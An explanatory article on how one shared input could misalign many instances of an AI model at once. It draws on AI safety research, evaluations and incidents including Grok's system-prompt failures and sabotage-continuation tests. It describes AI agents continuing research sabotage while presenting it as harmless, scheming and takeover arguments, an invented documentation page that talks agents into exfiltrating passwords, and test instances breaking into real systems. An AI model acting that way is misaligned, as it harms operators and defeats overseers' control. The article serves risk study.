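# Simultaneous misalignment of many AI model instances from one shared trigger

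## What the question is and why it arises

Simultaneous misalignment from a shared trigger is a possible failure of AI systems in which many running copies of one model, all previously well-behaved, begin to act harmfully at about the same time because they have read the same input. Misalignment here means reasoning or behaviour that goes against what the developer intended and that a reasonable person would object to. It does not include honest mistakes. The trigger might be a change to the instructions that an operator places before every conversation, a web page that thousands of copies open on the same day, or a message that one copy leaves for others. The possibility matters most where the copies work as agents, which write code, browse the web and operate other software with little supervision.

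### Copies and contexts

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To serve its users, a company loads the same weights onto many machines, and each machine runs them on many separate pieces of text. Each of these runs is called an instance. An instance's context is all the input it has, which consists of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any files it has opened, and the results of any tools it has used. If ten thousand customers ask for help at noon, roughly ten thousand instances of the same weights run at once, each with its own context and no access to the others.

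*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes current models as "in some sense stateless". They see only their current input. What one instance works out doesn't reach another unless the first writes it somewhere the second will read, such as a shared codebase, a memory file or a public website. The same limit applies within a single long job. When the record of the work outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the software condenses it, and the model continues with only the condensed version.

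Philosophers disagree about whether the many running instances of a model count as one AI or as thousands. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the abstract model from a single execution of it, a conversation, and the surrounding software scaffold, and mentions the open question of whether separate memories and plans make simultaneous runs different agents. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a view on which a single "helpful assistant" mind is present at once in every server that runs the model, because the same character traits appear across instances. Nothing below depends on which view is right. Instances share weights and therefore dispositions, so they are likely to react alike to the same text. They share no memory, which makes it hard for them to plan anything together.

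### Why a lasting goal seemed necessary

Older arguments about AI takeover involve a different scenario, in which an agent keeps one goal for a long time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. In his argument, aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will scale up until humanity has lost all control, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

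The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals will all pursue them. Staying alive is the standard example, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds resources, information and better cognition. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown a version of the thesis strong enough for the argument. A person may find money useful for many things, for example, but still be unwilling to rob a bank for it.

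Power is mostly useful for what one can do with it later, so an agent whose goal ends with the conversation has little use for influence it would gain next month. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a "schemer" as an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power afterwards, and argues that such an AI needs goals that extend beyond the episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. Carlsmith also conceded that a model with no interest beyond the current episode might try to escape or take over for the sake of its reward, especially if the episode is long. The danger therefore never strictly required a lasting goal, although the role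 of lasting goals made it seem general.

Misalignment that starts with some odd input and stops when the context closes seemed to escape this argument. An instance turned hostile by a strange document may have only an hour of work left, and unless it leaves a message somewhere, no other instance will take up its aim. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reasoned similarly in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It considered bad habits that survive from early training or arise by accidental generalisation. It saw no reason to expect these habits to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts, so it did not expect significant harm from them at current capability levels. It thought a rare misaligned act might still happen to fall on an occasion where it could do real damage, but expected such coincidences to be rare.

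That reasoning applies to one context at a time. If the same odd input reaches thousands of instances and misaligns many of them at once, it matters less that each is misaligned only briefly. Here, breadth means the number of instances misaligned at the same time, and persistence means how long one misaligned goal lasts. The question is how far breadth can substitute for persistence in the older arguments.

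### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 already used the terms "coherent" and "context-dependent" misalignment for this contrast, and the April document defines them. Misalignment is coherent when the assistant is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent, with misaligned computation playing a causal part in most of what it does. Such an agent may be careful enough that its behaviour looks normal in many situations. Misalignment is context-dependent when the assistant is better described as several sub-agents, perhaps a great many, that different inputs activate and at least one of which is misaligned. On inputs that don't activate a misaligned sub-agent, the assistant may really be safe rather than pretending to be. Once activated, a misaligned sub-agent can still be careful and covert.

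Misalignment ranges from fully coherent to a model that misbehaves on one unique prompt, and even then only with low probability. Anthropic proposes a rough measure of where a model falls in this range: the fraction of all possible inputs that elicit misaligned computation. Applying it would require perfect interpretability, the ability to read from a model's internals what it is computing. Nobody has that, and Anthropic adds that even with it, people might disagree about which reasoning to call misaligned.

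An exercise at Anthropic illustrates context-dependent misalignment. Researchers deliberately trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several contexts that shared one external memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the behaviour, but monitoring of the model's actual work caught it. Anthropic considered this consistent with a limitation it had already acknowledged, that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs under audit conditions.

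The proposed measure counts possible inputs but ignores how many instances receive each one, which matters for a shared trigger. Contexts that contain one particular paragraph are a tiny share of all possible contexts, but if that paragraph is in the system prompt of a popular product, it is in every context the product opens. If the paragraph triggers misalignment, a model close to the harmless end of the spectrum could have half its running instances misaligned within a day of the paragraph being added, with no change to its weights.

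Anthropic's document leaves room for this possibility. Anthropic thinks coherence makes misalignment more severe, partly because a coherent agent could take small actions in one context to prepare for bigger ones elsewhere. It writes that context-dependent misalignment could coordinate in this way only if the misaligned behaviour gained significant control over the inputs of future contexts, or if the same triggers were "reliably present in many similar contexts". A self-copying trigger, which makes the instances it affects pass it on to others, would be one way to gain that control. A broadcast trigger, which reaches many instances from one source without their help, would meet the second condition.

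### The chain

Spelled out, the hypothesis is that one input could do serious harm through many instances of a model, provided that all of the following happen:

1. The trigger reaches many running instances.
2. Many of the instances it reaches respond, which is to say that they adopt a misaligned stance (a goal, role or attitude that they then act on).
3. They turn the same way.
4. They do so within the same period, before anyone has removed the trigger or stopped them.
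5. Their actions add up to serious harm.

Suppose that 5,000 coding agents, all instances of one model, are working for various companies and using the same popular software library. Someone then alters a page of the library's documentation. If the page now simply lists a malicious package as the one to install, an agent that installs it has made an honest mistake that a human programmer might well have made too. But suppose the person instead wrote an argument that the operator is covering up a crime, and that a responsible assistant would quietly copy the company's passwords to an outside address as evidence. An instance that takes on this role has adopted a misaligned stance, and the page is a trigger.

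The following numbers are invented. By eleven o'clock, 3,000 of the 5,000 agents have opened the page, a reach of 60 percent. Most of them ignore the new text or report it to their users, but 300 accept it, a response rate of 10 percent. Of these, 240 start copying passwords. The other 60 do other things (one deletes a repository, another writes its user a letter of protest) and don't contribute to the common result. Then a maintainer restores the page, but this doesn't affect the instances that have already read it, because the text stays in their contexts until their jobs end or someone stops them. The companies stop the instances they can find, but by then half of the 240 have sent the passwords.

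That leaves 120 successful thefts, or 2.4 percent of the agents that were running. Whether this amounts to serious harm depends on where those 120 agents were working. If they were spread over 120 small firms, the thefts would cost the firms money that morning, and would do worse harm only if somebody at the outside address collected the passwords and used them. If all 120 were working inside one AI developer, with access to the software that trains and monitors its next model, the same number of thefts would be far more alarming. In both cases, the thefts could happen without any instance keeping its new goal beyond the morning.

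### Sudden turns

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, has stated the hypothesis most directly so far. Anderson wrote *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) in August, shortly after OpenAI described how a group of its agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anderson inferred from the episode that when one instance becomes misaligned in its context, others are likely to follow. Anderson advised giving more weight to "sudden turns" by large groups of agents, including groups in which no agent pursues a misaligned goal across contexts.

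Anderson sees two main pathways to such a turn. One is agent-to-agent spread, in which misaligned ideas or behaviours pass between agents much as a catchphrase passes between people. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) calls this "misalignment contagion" and warns that even small shifts in behaviour could compound as workflows grow to hundreds or thousands of coordinating agents.

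In environment-to-agent spread, the agents share an environment, such as a widely read website or the single large code repository where an AI company's staff work. Something in that environment makes the agents that read it misaligned. Anderson's candidates are a backdoor phrase, a potent meme, and a subliminal association, meaning a pattern in innocent-looking text that shifts a model's behaviour. One event then affects every agent in that environment. The altered documentation page is an example. If the agents it misaligned began pasting its text into their own code comments, agent-to-agent spread would follow.

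In the most extreme case, Anderson imagines sudden takeover attempts by all the agents working in a lab's repository. Anderson is cautious about how likely any of this is, and notes that failures of this type have many possible explanations, which imply different amounts of correlation between instances and between different models.

Redwood Research argues that an instance that picks up an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to recruit other instances to it, for example by tampering with their memory files or system prompts. It considers this kind of spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, though still quite unlikely with the models it was discussing, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. On this account, misalignment across many instances could produce persistent misalignment and would not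 have to substitute for it.

### Schemers and constant faults

Simultaneous misalignment from a shared trigger would look much the same from outside as schemers that had settled on a certain headline as their cue, since in both cases many instances act together after one input. But schemers are misaligned before they read the headline, which determines only when they act. With a shared trigger, the instances have no earlier misaligned goal, and the input both gives them one and sets the timing. Anderson rates correlated failures of this sort as less risky than coordinated schemers. That seems right, because schemers can wait for a good opportunity, while instances made misaligned by a web page act whenever they happen to have read it.

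A company may argue that its model is safe because tests have found no coherent goals that carry over between contexts. Anderson argues that even if the tests are correct, this doesn't rule out misalignment caused by a shared trigger. Redwood Research adds that this danger could arise at a lower level of capability than scheming, because a schemer has to get through most of its training and auditing unnoticed, whereas a model that becomes misaligned only in deployment has nothing to hide until then.

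The distinction is not sharp. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic began contrasting context-dependent misalignment with "pervasive" misalignment, which occurs over a broad range of inputs. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the company rated the expected harm from unknown, severe context-dependent misalignment as low, partly because current models would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or under test. Such a model would fit the definition of context-dependent misalignment but behave very much like a schemer.

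A fault that appears on every input is easier to distinguish from one that needs a trigger. If a model version put the same security hole into every program it wrote, all its instances would have the fault from release, without any trigger. Such a model would be at the top of Anthropic's scale, but it would also be easy to detect, because almost any test would reveal the fault. For narrow, context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies less on audits and more on monitoring and trial use inside the company, though trial use cannot cover a page that someone alters after release.

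## Why copies of one model tend to go wrong together

The 300 agents that accepted the altered documentation page in the earlier example never exchanged a message, but they ran on the same weights and had read the same paragraph. Those are the two main reasons to expect instances of one model to become misaligned together.

### Same weights, same text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The weights and the context determine the probabilities, so two instances of a model with the same context have the same chance of finishing the job and the same chance of copying the passwords, apart from tiny rounding differences. They may still write different things because the draws are random.

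Random sampling separates instances less than one might think. Suppose a text gives every instance that reads it a 20 percent chance of adopting a harmful stance, and 5,000 instances read it. Nobody could predict which instances will adopt the stance, because each samples independently, but the total will almost certainly lie between 900 and 1,100. Random differences between instances average out over a large population, so the proportion affected stays close to the 20 percent chance they all share.

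Differences in context matter more, because they change the probabilities themselves. One agent may read the altered page among forty other files, while another has a user who told it never to touch credentials. An instance summarising a contract has no passwords to copy, and one without network access can't send them anywhere. Companies may also run several versions of a model at the same time, and a text that works on one version may have no effect on another. Small differences can grow during a long job, since everything an instance writes becomes part of its own context.

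All this can reduce how many instances respond, but those that do are still not independent, because they are responding to the same page on the same morning.

### The average and the worst day

The usual measure of this tendency is the pairwise correlation, r. It is 0 if one instance's misbehaviour gives no information about another's, and 1 if any two instances always do the same thing.

Suppose that each of N instances has a probability p of misbehaving on a given day. On average Np of them will misbehave, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, does depend on r:

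Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent instances, each of which contributes p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of instances adds r times p(1 − p). Ten thousand instances form almost 100 million ordered pairs, so even a small r makes the pairs' total contribution larger than the independent variance.

A population of 10,000 instances might behave perfectly on 499 days out of 500. On the remaining day, a trigger reaches half of them and a fifth of those respond, so about 1,000 misbehave. That averages 2 a day over the 500 days, so p, the chance that a given instance misbehaves on a given day, is 0.0002. A second population of 10,000 could have the same p, but with every failure independent of the others. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, roughly measures how far a day's number of misbehaving instances typically falls from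 the average.

| | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per day | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | about 45 |
| On most days | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Worst day in 500 | about 7 | about 1,000 |

If copies failed independently, ten or more would fail on the same day about once in sixty years. The shared trigger makes 1,000 fail on the same day about once every year and a half.

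In this example, the correlation r is about 0.1. When a trigger is rare, r is almost equal to the share of all instances that become misaligned when it appears. That share is the reach multiplied by the response rate, which here is 1/2 × 1/5. A correlation that seems negligible can therefore mean that a tenth of all instances become misaligned at once.

The variation caused by a shared trigger grows in proportion to the number of instances. With a million instances under the same conditions, the average would be 200 failures a day. The standard deviation would rise only tenfold, to 14, if failures were independent, but a hundredfold, to about 4,500, with the shared trigger, and the bad day would bring 100,000 cases. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to groups of AI traders. It calls the correlated part of the variance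 a floor because it stays the same however many agents share the work.

The average failure rate is therefore a very poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. The rate is also hard to estimate when failures come in clusters. A company that watched all 10,000 instances in the example for three months would have about a five in six chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and might reasonably conclude that p was close to zero.

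Knowing r is not enough to determine how bad the worst day could be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a simple model of shared errors, in which copies of one model all have the same outcome with probability r and otherwise succeed or fail independently. Applied to misbehaviour, with the p and r of the example, it gives the same average and standard deviation, but on one day in 50,000 all 10,000 instances misbehave at once. A company that knew the average and the correlation exactly would therefore still not know whether to prepare for 1,000 cases or for 10,000.

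In its April document, Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview ever tried to sabotage its work, it would probably try more than once, because its decisions on separate occasions would be roughly independent. Even if the model attempted sabotage at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attempt, there would be about a 63 percent chance that it made either no attempt or at least two. Repeated attempts would give the monitors that review its work afterwards more than one opportunity to catch it. A shared trigger would also produce many attempts, and a thousand at once are easier to notice than one, but they would all be under way before anyone had learned from the first.

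### How alike models err

The size of r in practice has to be measured, and most of the available measurements concern mistakes rather than misaligned conduct. Many come from research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even when it is better than each of the alternatives, because everyone who uses it makes the same errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about language models, because a small number of them now underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, and one fault can appear in all three sectors at the same time.

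For copies of a single model, the clearest figures come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on questions with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and on many questions all ten were right or all ten were wrong. The number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which comes to 1.4 for these ten copies. Forty copies were worth about 1.5. (By the same formula, the 10,000 instances in the example above are worth about ten.)

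Begin and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation between copies. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but the copies also got noticeably more answers wrong. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. In this experiment, varying the surrounding text therefore made the copies less correlated, but much of the correlation remained.

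Some of the likeness between copies comes from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers that graders prefer. This stage alone raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one size of the open model Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in another. Begin and colleagues argue that it pushes every copy towards the same favoured answer. However, all their models were small by current standards, and their question set was built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies look more alike than they would on other questions.

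Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same mid-sized model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of that overlap may come from the handover, since the second agent works from what the first produced. But the association weakened when the second agent was a different model, so sharing a model accounts for at least part of it.

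Different models also make similar errors, though to a lesser extent. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions and 42 percent on another. Random picking would give 33 and 13 percent. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

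Later work on narrower tasks found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model answered 90 percent correctly. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

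The pattern appears in programs as well as in exam answers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 48 programs that coding agents wrote from one specification, and finds that they failed on the same inputs far too often for the failures to be independent. This was true even of programs written by different agents or in different programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

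Raw agreement can exaggerate how similar two models are, because models in general tend to choose some of the same wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this when comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the remaining models to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong answer, then measured agreement beyond that. The excess was modest. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible), it averaged 0.17 for pairs whose ordinary writing had the most patterns in common and 0.09 for pairs whose writing had the fewest. However, the correction removes some of the agreement that matters for a shared trigger, because a question that leads every model to the same wrong answer makes them fail together, as a trigger would.

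Using different models reduces the risk that they go wrong together, but choosing them from different developers seems to add little. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no further reduction when the second model also came from another developer. In Kim and colleagues' two question sets, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect, but they had only 21 pairs of models and could easily have missed a small one.

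Capability seems to matter more. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more alike their remaining errors, even when the models had different developers and architectures. Ross and colleagues found the same trend in trading decisions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reported it too, and found that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants one model to monitor another. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but those errors will be more likely to coincide.

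Ross and colleagues separate the reasons agents behave alike. They take the part of each agent's behaviour that a sensible response to the facts doesn't explain, and split its variance into three components. The first, a, comes from the model and is common to all its copies. The second, e, comes from the environment and affects every agent in it, whatever its model. The third, i, is specific to the individual agent. The correlation between two copies of one model is then (a + e)/(a + e + i), and the correlation between two agents running different models is e/(a + e + i).

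The averages of 0.68 and 0.40 from Begin and colleagues give a rough illustration of this. About 40 percent of the variance would come from what all the models had in common, including the questions themselves and overlapping training data. Another 28 percent would come from being the same model, which is the only part that mixing models removes. The remaining 32 percent would be individual variation.

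Votes among different models can fail for the same reason. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) warns that quite different models may fail together if they all consult one corrupted source. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) adds that such models typically share a prompt template.

Ross and colleagues directly tested the effect of a shared text in a simulated market for a single asset. Each AI trader received an estimate of the asset's true value and eight pieces of market commentary. When the commentary was general and mixed, every order from the AI traders pushed the price towards the true value. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to trade on a lower figure, the share of orders that did so fell to 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a market made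 up entirely of AI traders, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of traders who bought and sold at random.

This experiment comes closest to a shared trigger, since one text misled a whole population at once and each extra agent made things worse. But like the students of Colombian law, the agents made honest mistakes while trying to do the task well, in this case trading. A model that is easy to misinform may still refuse to steal passwords. The measurements make it plausible that instances would also respond alike to a text that changes their stance, but they don't show what share of instances would respond at all.

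### Contexts that already contain misconduct

A trigger could be an argument or a command, but it could also be a record of work that a new instance takes over from an agent that has already begun to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how Claude models respond to such records.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company without human intervention. The scenarios differ in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's continued operation. An earlier round of evaluation, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), compared safety research with ordinary work such as improving a model's mathematics.

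In the basic test the model starts with a clean context. UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tried: an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Opus 4.7, and the released models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In the continuation test, another model writes a realistic record of an agent that intends to sabotage the research and begins to do so. The testers cut the record off partway and give it to the model under test as the history of its own task. They then check whether the model points out and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it. Mythos Preview continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 in none.

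Mythos Preview was also more deceptive when it did carry on. In cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage, it continued to reason about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why the models differ.

According to Anthropic's April document, an outside partner gave an early Mythos Preview a research record containing small-scale undermining. The model was "more than twice as likely" as Opus 4.6 to continue the undermining. This is very probably the same test, so the two reports should count as one finding. Anthropic noted that the bad behaviour in the record was artificial and that the result did not apply directly to the dangers it was assessing, but still considered the result material.

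Across the two tests, models that never began sabotage from a clean context sometimes continued it when they found it in their history, as one would expect from context-dependent misalignment. The rates are low, and the zero for Opus 4.7 suggests that the tendency does not simply grow with each new model. This difference between models also means that two versions running side by side might respond very differently to one trigger.

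The 7 percent is an average over many different records, so it isn't enough to predict how many of 3,000 instances of Mythos Preview would carry on if they all took over the same record. If every record has a 7 percent chance of drawing in any instance that reads it, about 210 would carry on. But if 7 percent of the records draw in every instance and the rest draw in none, either all 3,000 would carry on or none would.

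Both cases have the same average, but they differ in how dangerous a shared record is. If 3,000 instances read one record, the first case would yield about 210 saboteurs whichever record it was. In the second case, most records would yield none and a few would yield 3,000. An attacker who could try out many texts beforehand would search for one of those few, much as people already search for jailbreaks that work across many prompts. To tell the two cases apart, testers would have to run each record many times and publish the results for each one.

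The test may also misstate the true rate, because models can sometimes notice that another model wrote part of their history. UK AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. A model that recognises a made-up record might play along, as it would with a story, in which case the true rate is lower than 7 percent. Or it might suspect a test and behave better than usual, in which case the true rate is higher.

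Playing along would still matter outside a test, because an instance that copies real passwords while staying in character has still copied them. UK AISI points out that where several models share a research environment, one could well inherit work that another began. The record of that work would be genuine, so a model that passes the continuation test only because it notices the record is forged could do worse in that situation.

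## Inputs that a deployment gives to every instance

A record of earlier sabotage in a job affects only the instance that takes over that job. Other parts of the context are the same for every instance a product starts, so a single edit to one of those parts can affect the whole population.

### How software builds a context

When a user of the social network X tags Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, ordinary software builds the context, which is everything the model reads before replying. In a typical product, the context begins with the system prompt, which also defines the tools the model can use, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* A description of each tool follows. The software then adds retrieved material, such as the thread the user is replying to or search results, and anything the product has stored in memory about this user or project.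 The user's request usually comes last. The software builds the context again for the next request.

The model keeps no copy of its system prompt. The software fetches the same stored text for each new context, so an edit reaches every new context, typically within minutes, unless the company releases the change in stages. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, who pointed out that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

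How quickly a new system prompt reaches the running instances depends on how soon the old instances finish. A chatbot's reply takes seconds or minutes, so almost every instance running a little later has the new prompt. Coding agents can work for hours, and many keep the prompt they started with. If agents that keep their prompt run for ten hours each and start at a steady rate, only about a tenth of those running an hour after the change will have the new one.

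A tool description reaches every instance that has the tool, which may include instances in many companies' products. A retrieved page reaches only instances whose searches return it, and a memory file usually belongs to one user or project. The system prompt is the most reliable way to reach every instance of a single product.

### Grok in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok's replies on X, which restored a set of instructions the company had stopped using. According to xAI's later account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed bad replies the next morning, began testing which instructions were responsible, and concluded that three lines were. One told Grok that it tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it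 to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply just like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have thought they would only make the bot livelier. According to xAI, they caused harm by changing how Grok handled what users had written. Grok should have answered a hateful post responsibly or refused to go along with it. With the old instructions in its context, it instead prioritized consistency with the earlier posts in the thread, "including any unsavory posts". In some cases it also set aside its core values to make a reply more engaging, and it reinforced any leanings users had already drawn out of it.

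Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases when nobody had asked for such content. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, when xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old instructions, reworked the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

During those 16 hours, nearly every instance replying on X presumably received the shared lines. The share that produced hateful replies is unknown, because xAI did not report how many replies there were or how many were hateful. It was probably far below 100 percent, since xAI said the failure happened in "certain circumstances" and with certain user prompts. The effect of the lines also depended on the text of each thread, and most threads on X contain no Nazi slogans for a bot to match.

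### The dispute over the cause

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget he doubted that a system prompt could explain Grok's hateful replies and thought a change in training was more likely. He said that relying on a system prompt alone to hold Grok back would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". A developer would try to prevent hate speech in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's conduct, or would at least run a second model to catch hateful replies.

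However, Messing was discussing a different line, and spoke before xAI named the three. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on the same Monday, 7 July, xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. After the outbreak, users noticed that xAI had deleted the sentence about political incorrectness, and many blamed that sentence. Musk had also announced a significantly improved Grok a few days earlier. With so many changes in one week, the timing alone can't show which was responsible.

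xAI's account has the advantage that the company could test its explanation directly, by running the bot with and without each line. But it didn't publish those tests. It also made several repairs at once, including a ban on hate speech before Grok posts, so the end of the outbreak doesn't prove that the three lines had caused it.

The two explanations are compatible, and Engadget judged a combination of causes, including the training data, more likely than a faulty prompt alone. Training determines what a model will do when told to match the tone of an extremist thread. The restored lines would explain why all the instances on X received that instruction on the same night. If Messing is right that the weakness was in the weights, shared prompts become more worrying, because such a weakness could go unnoticed for months until a routine prompt edit triggers it in every instance.

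Redwood Research offers another interpretation of the MechaHitler case. Its post lists the case as an example of misaligned tendencies spreading during deployment, with instances communicating them to one another through the internet, perhaps unintentionally. Grok posts in public and reads the thread before it replies, so one instance's hateful reply can become part of the next instance's context. xAI's account of Grok reinforcing hate speech in the same thread is consistent with this, although the company blamed users' posts. The later Grok 4 also found a meme about itself by searching the web, which shows that online content about Grok can reach an instance through search.

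It is not known how much of the outbreak spread through copying between instances. Measuring this would require comparing Grok's replies in threads that already contained a hateful Grok post with its replies in similar threads that didn't, and no such comparison has appeared. The most likely explanation is that the restored instructions acted first, as a broadcast trigger, and copying then added to their effect. Without the broadcast, it is hard to explain why a previously rare trait appeared all over X within a day.

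### Grok in May 2025

Two months earlier, a cruder change had affected the same bot. Grok began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that someone had made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to the prompt Grok used on X. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, the company said that an employee had got around its code review, but it didn't name the employee or disclose how the change worked. Grok's replies to users described instructions to accept the story as real and bring it up "even if the query is unrelated". A chatbot's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, though this one matches what users saw. By the next day Grok seemed to be behaving normally.

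If the wording was roughly as Grok reported, this is close to a pure case of a broadcast trigger. The instruction applied to every query, whatever the thread, and required only a few easy sentences on a fixed subject. Instances had little reason to differ, except in whether they recognised the instruction as improper and declined to follow it. The July instructions, by contrast, specified a manner of replying, and the content depended on the thread.

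The May change followed a similar one in February 2025, when an xAI engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted that problem too. After May, xAI added checks to its code review, promised constant monitoring and published Grok's system prompt, but the July update still ran for 16 hours. Restricting who may edit the prompt might not have helped, because xAI described the July change as a side effect of an update to other code.

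### One false statement in thousands of tests

Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests also gave many instances the same misleading text, with a very different result. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some environments were connected to the internet, and a few instances broke into real organisations' systems.

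Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A fuller assessment in September (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident and a seventh run, from transcripts that the first review had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

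One in 23,500 is only a lower bound on the response rate, and the true rate could be much higher. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and Anthropic doesn't say how many had an open connection, or how many had both the connection and the false statement. An instance in a sealed environment couldn't have attacked anyone, however misaligned it was. If only 1,000 runs had been comparable, six would be 0.6 percent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations across several customers, but it doesn't report how many of the simulations had an open connection either.

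Four of the six runs came from one scenario, in which the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. All four were runs of Claude Opus 4.7 and all four attacked the real company, though Anthropic says each instance worked alone and never tried to coordinate with others. Anthropic has not published how often it ran that scenario, so the rate within it might have been quite high, which the average would not show.

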